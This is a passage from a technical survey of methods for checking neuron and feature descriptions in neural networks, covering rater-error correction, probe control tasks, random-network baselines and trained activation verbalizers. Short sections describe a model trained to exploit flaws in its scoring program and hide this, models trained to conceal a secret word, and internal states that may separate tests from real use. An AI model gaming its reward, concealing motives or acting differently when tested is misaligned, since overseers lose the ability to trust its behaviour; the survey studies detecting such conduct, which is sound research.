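The estimate varies least when $q(x)$ is proportional to $|h(x)|\,p(x)$. Calculating this requires knowing which pictures fit the description, which is what the raters are supposed to find out, so the researchers used guesses from SigLIP instead. This took about 30 times fewer ratings than uniform sampling to reach the same error. Choosing pictures by activation alone reduced the number of ratings less, but was still much better than choosing uniformly, so the method doesn't depend on having a model like SigLIP.

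### Allowing for raters' mistakes

Crowd workers gave the wrong answer about 13 per cent of the time, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". This is a serious problem for rare concepts. At that rate, a worker looking for ground beetles in all 50,000 pictures would find about 44 of the 50 and wrongly mark about 6,500 other pictures.

Bayes' rule takes this into account. Suppose that $y$ of $r$ raters say yes, each is wrong with probability $\eta = 0.13$, and the probability before any votes is $\pi$. The probability that the picture fits the description is then

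$$\frac{(1-\eta)^{y}\,\eta^{\,r-y}\,\pi}{(1-\eta)^{y}\,\eta^{\,r-y}\,\pi + \eta^{\,y}\,(1-\eta)^{r-y}\,(1-\pi)}.$$

With two raters, this works out as follows:

| Votes | Average | Majority | Bayes, $\pi = 0.01$ | Bayes, $\pi = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| yes, no | 0.5 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| no, no | 0 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

When two people agree that they see a beetle, they are almost certainly right if there was an even chance of a beetle to begin with, but still more likely to be wrong than right if the beetle is rare.

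Oikarinen and colleagues report that the Bayesian method needed about a fifth as many ratings for the same error. This reduction came from using SigLIP to set $\pi$ separately for each picture, so the resulting score depends partly on SigLIP's output. With $\pi = 0.01$ for every picture, the method did about as well as a majority vote. The formula also assumes that raters make mistakes independently, but two people who don't know what a ground beetle looks like will probably make the same mistake.

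Together, the two methods cut the cost to $0.72 per description, for 90 pictures with two raters each, or $720 for the whole study. The expected error was 12 per cent of the true correlation with SigLIP and 16 per cent without it. These figures come from a trial with five neurons chosen for their unambiguous concepts, so they are probably optimistic for vague descriptions.

Without SigLIP's guesses in the votes, the describers' average correlations for the two networks were:

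| Describer | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, one concept | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.123 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.067 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.094 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.077 |

Linear Explanations still comes first, but on ResNet-50 it leads Describe-and-Dissect by only 0.02. The standard errors are 0.011 and 0.013, so another sample of 100 neurons might have reversed the order.

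### Random labels for a probe

A good score and careful raters don't help if the matching method could have found a match anywhere. This worry first arose about probes in the usual sense of small trained classifiers. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much a probe can do by memorising.

They used ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector, and trained probes to predict whether the word was a noun, a verb or another of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always count as an adverb. There is nothing linguistic to find in such labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The difference is the probe's selectivity:

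$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

On the real task, the three probes were almost equally accurate. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units learned random labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. In a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe of this kind did slightly better on random labels (93.0 per cent) than on real ones (92.3 per cent). Dropout, the usual way to limit such probes at the time, generally didn't help.

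Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to recover from the first layer, and that identity is usually enough to predict part of speech. On an untrained network built on ELMo's basic word vectors, the probe reached 96.3 per cent accuracy with a selectivity of only 20.6.

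*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn the random labels. In its experiments, control accuracy dropped substantially when a random language model replaced the trained one, so this accuracy must also depend on the representation. It varies with the representation in Hewitt and Liang's own results too, where one type of linear probe scores 75.7 per cent on the control task for the untrained network, and 71.2 and 65.2 per cent for ELMo's two layers. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the representation. If it is low, Barez and colleagues conclude only that we can't tell what the probe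 relied on.

Later studies use controls that target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict success from a language model's internal states. A probe could do this by detecting a state's position in the text and predicting the usual success rate there. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, so position predicts the real and shuffled labels equally well. Probes trained on the real labels still did better than those trained on shuffled labels, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other. So position can't fully explain the probes' performance, but an unanticipated shortcut might.

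The equivalent control for labels is to pair descriptions with the wrong units. Huang and colleagues did this, as did Chen, and their scores fell to about zero. However, units in an untrained network might have been just as easy to describe.

### Labels for features of untrained transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made several random versions of each model. One was the model before training. For another, they replaced all the trained parameters with random numbers of the same mean and variance. For a third, they did the same but kept the trained tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. They trained sparse autoencoders on each version, had a language model describe 100 features per autoencoder,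 and scored the descriptions with EleutherAI's fuzzing and detection tests.

In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped across the layers. The gap was wider in small models, which fits an earlier finding that such scores separate trained from random networks with a single layer. Scores fell to near chance when Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of every token's vector, so that the same word got a different vector each time it appeared.

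That last control suggests that the scores can come from features that respond to single tokens. A random network does the same arithmetic each time, so a given token tends to produce similar vectors wherever it occurs. An autoencoder can devote a feature to that token, and a describer can name the token. For example, one feature of the untrained model responds to "trainers". Its explanation begins "Nouns denoting people who train others", although one of its three top examples is about Asics shoes.

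To detect such features, Heap and colleagues measured how a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share that falls on token $t$, the spread is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t .$$

The entropy of a feature's responses across tokens is 0 bits if it responds only to "trainers" and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight tokens. Entropy rose from early to late layers in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and still got good scores for their descriptions. The researchers admit that entropy doesn't measure abstractness, since a feature could respond to many tokens for no reason, but combining it with the label score shows a difference that the label score alone misses.

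Heap and colleagues don't claim that trained models lack meaningful features. They claim that a high average label score isn't evidence of them. One might still object that their main test, fuzzing, is a poor instrument. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, rescored the same features while changing one part of the procedure at a time, and measured reliability as

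$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

the share of the variation that reflects stable differences between features. Merely rewording the explanations left fuzzing with a reliability of 0.24 and 0.27 in two models, against 0.82 and 0.93 for detection. But this doesn't rescue the label scores. Heap and colleagues got similar results with detection, and they compared averages over 100 features, which van der Ben and colleagues found to be fairly stable.

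Scores for individual features were unreliable. When van der Ben and colleagues drew a new random set of examples from the same collection of text, the reliability of simulation scores was about zero, and that of detection scores was 0.18 and 0.07. The ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. Reliability could be low partly because the features hardly differ in quality, since the formula depends on how much they vary. Either way, a researcher who picks the top ten features for closer study is picking largely at random.

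### Random parts in the autoencoder

A later test keeps the trained language model and randomises parts of the autoencoder instead. The autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder holds each feature's direction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed one or the other at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, they let each direction move as long as its cosine with its random starting point stayed at or above 0.8.

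The labels for these restricted autoencoders scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. With a random decoder, the encoder can still learn when to activate a feature, so the feature may follow a real pattern in the text. With a random encoder, each feature is close to a random direction in a trained network, and Bolukbasi and colleagues had already found that people see patterns in the top sentences for such directions. The comparison undermines the inference that, because we can describe these features, the autoencoder has found the network's own features.

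Korznikov and colleagues also tested that step on artificial data whose true features they had created themselves. When some features were much more common than others, as is likely in real text, three of four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, while the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Those three still accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data.

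### What the checks leave to an intervention

Each of these checks removes one way for a match to be misleading:

| Check | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Missing and extra labels | A score that can't detect descriptions that are too narrow or too broad | Whether any available description is good |
| Ratings across the full range of activation | A label that fits only the top pictures | Mistakes that raters share |
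| Control task with random labels | A probe that succeeds by memorising | Shortcuts that the control doesn't imitate |
| Untrained subject network | A match that the inputs and the architecture produce without learning | What the trained network does with the feature |
| Random parts in the autoencoder | A score that doesn't depend on learning the features | Whether features that beat the baseline are the network's own |

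A unit could pass all of these checks even if no later layer uses it, because none of them changes the unit's activation and observes the output. Passing them is necessary, but it can't replace an intervention.

Interventions need controls as well. Korznikov and colleagues edited a language model's activations through autoencoder features and checked whether the intended fact changed while others stayed the same. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. A successful edit therefore doesn't by itself show that training found the right directions. A failed edit can also mislead. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction doesn't test whether a network needs the information, and that a new probe trained after the removal may still find it.

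## Language models trained to describe activations

Since at least 2024, researchers have trained language models to write descriptions from an activation alone. People don't have to describe the input or collect the texts that most activate a neuron. Such a model, or verbalizer, can describe a language model's whole activation vector at a single token. But training makes the description fit the activation, so a good fit is no longer independent evidence that the description is true.

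### Answering questions about an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended a 2024 method called LatentQA to train verbalizers that answer many kinds of question. The oracle's prompt contains a question, such as whether a film review is positive, and a placeholder token for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, they add the activation $v$ to the placeholder's own vector $h$, scaled to the same length:

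$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The later layers then process the sum like any other vector. The training data contained about a million examples, each with a question and a known answer. Some questions were about a model's instructions, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and others were about which words came just before or after the activation.

One test used 20 versions of a language model, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracle had not been trained on activations from altered models like these.

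Like other verbalizers, an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns. Reconstruction can't easily explain correct answers about the secret words, which were not in the text, but it could explain correct answers about a review's tone. An oracle may also guess the answer from the question, for example by answering yes when we ask whether a model has taken its user to be Russian.

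### From a vector to text and back

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid leading questions by training an autoencoder instead of asking questions. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a restricted code. Here the input is an activation and the code is a short English text.

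The verbalizer starts as a copy of the subject network. The researchers prompt it to describe a vector, and in the prompt they replace a special token's usual vector with the activation $h$ multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes a text $z$ of a few short paragraphs. A second copy of the subject network, the reconstructor, reads only this text. It keeps only the layers up to the one that produced $h$. A learned linear map plus a constant then turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of $h$.

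Writing $V$ for the verbalizer and $R$ for the reconstructor, training reduces the average squared error

$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E_h\, \mathbb E_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)} \big[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\big],$$

where every $h$ has length 1. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with texts as inputs and activations as targets. The verbalizer needs a different method because it affects the error only through the words it happens to choose, and a word cannot be adjusted by a small amount. It therefore learns by reinforcement learning, with the negative of the error as its reward. For each activation, the program samples several texts and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If four texts lead to errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the average is 0.3, so the first two become more likely and the last becomes less likely.

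The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal L}{\mathbb E_h \lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. For example, the activations $(1, 0)$, $(0.8, 0.6)$, $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0, 1)$ have the mean $(0.6, 0.6)$ and lie at an average squared distance of 0.28 from it. If the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.07, the FVE is $1 - 0.07/0.28 = 0.75$. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built autoencoders for three of the Claude language models made by their company, Anthropic, and reached values between 0.6 and 0.8.

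### Keeping the text readable

Minimizing the squared error does not require readable text. In some early runs, the verbalizer's output became garbled while the FVE rose. The researchers prevent this in two ways.

Both networks get a warm start before reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.5 reads many passages, each cut off at a random point, and writes down what a language model would probably be using to predict the next word. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

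During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its warm-start version $V_0$. In its usual form, training maximises

$$\mathbb E_{z \sim V(\cdot\mid h)}\big[-\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(V(\cdot \mid h)\,\Vert\, V_0(\cdot \mid h)\big),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which *Translating Neuralese* used to compare listeners' beliefs. A text that $V_0$ would almost never write is costly even if the reconstructor can use it. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, set $\beta$ to 0.01 for a smaller language model.

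Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the descriptions contained a hidden code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the usable information must be in the text's meaning rather than its exact wording.

### Editing "rabbit" to "mouse"

One of their case studies uses a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 completes it with a line about a starving rabbit. The verbalizer's description of the activation at the line break mentions a rabbit several times, before the model has written any of the second line. This suggests that the activation contains information about the coming rhyme.

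To test this, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description. They ran the reconstructor on the original text $z$ and the edited text $z'$, and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break:

$$\Delta = R(z') - R(z), \qquad h \rightarrow h + \alpha \lVert h\rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

With a large enough $\alpha$, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat. When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited text, the output didn't change.

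The edited text contains the word "mouse", so the added vector may make that word more likely wherever it is applied. Adding it at other positions would be a useful control. Another of their experiments partly addresses this problem. They asked the model for an odd number but told it that even numbers earned a reward, and it usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did, even though the edit named no particular number. However, the model's preference for even numbers was fragile and did not reappear in the public version of the model.

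### How often the descriptions are false

Verbalizers often invent details. One description of the couplet's activation wrongly included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as part of the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a substantial share of such checkable statements were false, and that this share changed little during training. Statements about a text's theme were more reliable than specific ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64 per cent of statements about themes were accurate, compared with 28 per cent of those about particular people or things and 24 per cent of those about other details.

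Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found a worse trend when they repeated the training on three other language models, all open, in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. As the FVE rose, so did the share of statements that the source text contradicted or did not support. This share was between 76 and 93 per cent in the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. It includes statements that the text does not support but does not contradict, so it is not directly comparable with the original rate.

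The same texts can still be informative. For example, a description that wrongly names a Korean king can still show that the source text is about Korean history. Lek and colleagues gave the descriptions to a separate language model that saw neither the source text nor the activation. The model answered 79 to 86 per cent of questions about the source correctly, and picked the true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. It had not been trained together with the verbalizer, so the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

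### Identifying a vector without describing it

Statements about the source text are fairly easy to check, but statements about what an activation does inside the network are harder. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction does not test the latter at all.

They imagine a description that lists the words a state occurs with, such as "sorry", and then gives the state's purpose, which is to make bad news sound gentler. The reconstructor may be able to find the right vector from the list of words alone. If so, deleting the purpose doesn't lower the score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class changes the score only to the extent that the new words change the reconstructed vector.

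The formula for the reward supports them, because the text enters it only through $R(z)$. Two texts with the same reconstruction earn the same reward, even if one is true and the other false. We can take this further. Let $\sigma$ be a rule that exchanges texts one for one, for instance by swapping "dog" and "recipe" throughout. Suppose a new verbalizer writes $\sigma(z)$ wherever the old one wrote $z$, and a new reconstructor $R'$ reverses the swap before reading. Then

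$$R'\big(\sigma(z)\big) = R\big(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(z))\big) = R(z),$$

and the squared error is exactly the same. CLIP's loss has a similar freedom, since rotating all its vectors changes nothing. In the autoencoder, only the warm start and the penalty favour the ordinary meanings of words.

Intervening on a model's internal state can test what that state does. Šekrst and Geld contrast reconstruction with an earlier experiment in which a Claude model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When researchers replaced a "Texas" feature with a "California" one, the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If the label "Texas" had been wrong, this test could have exposed the error.

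Bazzani and Mossing tested one kind of causal statement directly. They showed the language model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a misleading mark next to a wrong answer, then removed the mark to see whether it had caused the model's mistake. A judge model tried to tell from the verbalizer's text alone whether the mark was the cause. The judge's performance stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, although reconstruction continued to improve. This may be because the activation contains little information about what the model would have done without the mark.

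### Starting from false descriptions

An experiment from the summer of 2026, which Lek and colleagues cite, tested how much the result depends on the warm start. The researchers trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B. They used Claude's usual summaries for the warm start of one, and for the other they asked Claude to write false statements related to each passage. A judge model rated the verbalizers' statements about 1,000 new texts, counting a statement as plausible if it was true of the text.

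| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE after training | Plausible statements after warm start | Plausible statements after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders ended up reconstructing activations almost equally well, but the ordinary one's statements were about ten times as likely to be plausible. Reinforcement learning barely corrected the false descriptions and made the ordinary descriptions less accurate.

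Training removed text that was useless for reconstruction. When the researchers added a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage to every summary, the verbalizer dropped it within 100 steps. A sentence that is always the same gives the reconstructor no information about the activation, and it takes up space in a text of limited length. A false statement that varies with the passage can survive because the reconstructor can learn what it correlates with.

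The false summaries almost always quoted the passage's last word correctly, however, and the paragraph about that word seems to account for most of the reconstruction quality. An autoencoder that started from this paragraph alone reached an FVE of 0.67. The experiment also used a small, older language model and a fifth of the usual number of documents, so larger autoencoders may depend less on their warm start.

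### Checking the descriptions by other means

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not treat a high FVE as proof that a description is true. They warn that the verbalizer may draw inferences that go beyond the activation, and nobody can tell which part of the activation led to a particular phrase. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes, giving more weight to statements that recur at neighbouring tokens, and treating the descriptions as hypotheses. In their tests, true statements recurred more often than false ones. Removing true statements harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, but this difference was too noisy to use for judging individual statements.

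The researchers followed this advice in their own case studies. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, and even before a mention of vodka, the most obvious cue. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and found examples with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. In another case, the model ignored a calculator tool rigged to return 492 and reported the correct answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and a separate method that traces the influence of features supported this.

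Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also tests the descriptions on a model that researchers had trained, for an earlier study, to exploit flaws in the program that scores its answers and to conceal this. For example, the model adds chocolate to recipes. An automated auditor with access to the verbalizer identified the hidden motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, even without the model's training data. Without the verbalizer, it succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time.

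But the verbalizer began as a copy of the secretive model, so its weights already contained the secret, and it might have revealed the motive regardless of which activation it received. Verbalizers for a later layer had the same origin but did not mention the scoring program, which is evidence against this possibility. Running the successful verbalizer on activations from an ordinary model would be a more direct test.

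Šekrst and Geld reply that independent checks are hardest to find for the uses people care about most. For example, nobody can look up whether a real model believes it is being tested. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test scenarios more realistic, the verbalizer tended to mention testing less often. This supports the idea that some internal state distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but that state could represent how artificial a prompt sounds rather than a belief about being tested. Šekrst and Geld propose reporting statements that identify a state separately from statements about its role, and testing a sample of the statements about role by editing the text and steering the model, as in the rabbit experiment.

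### Attempts to reduce false statements

Some of the problem may come from the squared error. Lek and colleagues show that it gives no credit for certain kinds of information. Suppose that activations with description $z$ have the mean $\mu$, and that the reconstructor's guess $u$ has length 1. The expected error is $2 - 2\,u\cdot\mu$, which is lowest when $u$ points along $\mu$:

$$\min_{\lVert u\rVert = 1} \mathbb E\big[\lVert h - u\rVert^2 \mid z\big] = 2 - 2\lVert\mu\rVert.$$

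If an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down, the mean is zero and the error is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but the mean of the remaining two is also zero. The error stays at 2, so the description gets no credit even though it is true and useful.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", the reconstructor can use the word "horizontal" to determine that the original activation was "right".

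| Subject network | Unsupported statements, squared error | Unsupported statements, Flow-NLA | Correct answers, squared error | Correct answers, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

The separate reader gets about as much information about the source from the new descriptions as from the old ones, and the new descriptions contain fewer unsupported statements. But most of their statements are still unsupported, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward may also favour unsupported wording.

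Bazzani and Mossing rewarded truth directly by having a judge model compare each description with the source text and likely continuations. When they did this throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false statements, mainly by becoming vague. For example, a description that had named a Korean language club changed to one of an academic event "likely" in a university setting. Using the judge only for a final 50 steps made the statements considerably more accurate with little extra vagueness, but the verbalizer became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had inserted into the activations.

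In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) train a model to reconstruct the source text itself, with rewards for preserving its gist, details, names and numbers. A separate model then answers questions from the reconstruction. This improved answers about gist by up to 17.1 percentage points over the strongest earlier method, and answers about details by up to 9.3. Further rounds of training also made the reconstructions more repetitive.

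Both methods check statements against a text. They can penalise a description that mentions a king who is not in the text, but they cannot directly check whether an activation causes a model to soften bad news.

### Human witnesses and trained describers

Andreas and Klein compared a network's messages with descriptions that people had given to an imaginary robot years before the network existed, so nobody could have adjusted the descriptions to fit the messages. The annotators for MILAN did see what activated each neuron, but no training procedure rewarded them for matching it. Human descriptions can be vague, careless or too specific, but their errors have little reason to follow the network's representations closely. An autoencoder, by contrast, is trained to improve reconstruction, so it can learn descriptions that are false but still encode the activations. Testing on new activations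 rules out memorised examples, but a false code that works on the training data can work on new data too.

GPT-4's simulation of neurons is a middle case, because GPT-4 both wrote the explanations and predicted activations from them, but was not trained to make the predictions match the real activations. The procedure therefore could not give "dog" a private meaning, whereas a verbalizer and a reconstructor can learn one together. A neuron's label also describes its behavior on every input, so a single new sentence can count against it. There are fewer ways to show that a verbalizer's text is wrong, because it describes only one activation at one token.

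Verbalizers can describe activations on a much larger scale than human annotators can. MILAN's 60,000 human annotations covered about 20,000 neurons, each with one set of pictures. A trained verbalizer can describe any activation from its layer, including combinations of concepts that no single neuron represents. But verbalizers require a lot of computation. Each description takes up to about 500 tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning for a 27-billion-parameter language model took a day and a half on 16 specialised processors.

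The method also still depends on human language. The subject network and Claude, which writes the warm-start summaries, both learned from human writing, and the verbalizer and reconstructor begin as copies of the subject network. If a verbalizer and a person both describe a passage as a sad letter, they may agree because the verbalizer has learned how people usually describe such passages. The secret-word test is more informative than such agreement because the text being processed does not contain the answer.

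Using a different language model to describe the activations does not remove this shared background. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trains one model to describe the activations of several others. It presents the descriptions as showing what can be recovered from an activation, not as causal explanations.

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, used existing labels to train language models to describe a sparse autoencoder feature from its direction alone. The labels came from a public collection and were based on the texts that activate each feature most. For the largest model, the new descriptions agreed with the existing labels for up to 56 per cent of 1,000 features chosen for the quality of their labels. They note that agreement does not show that either description is correct. If a label fits only the texts that activate the feature most, a model trained on it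 may repeat the mistake without seeing those texts.
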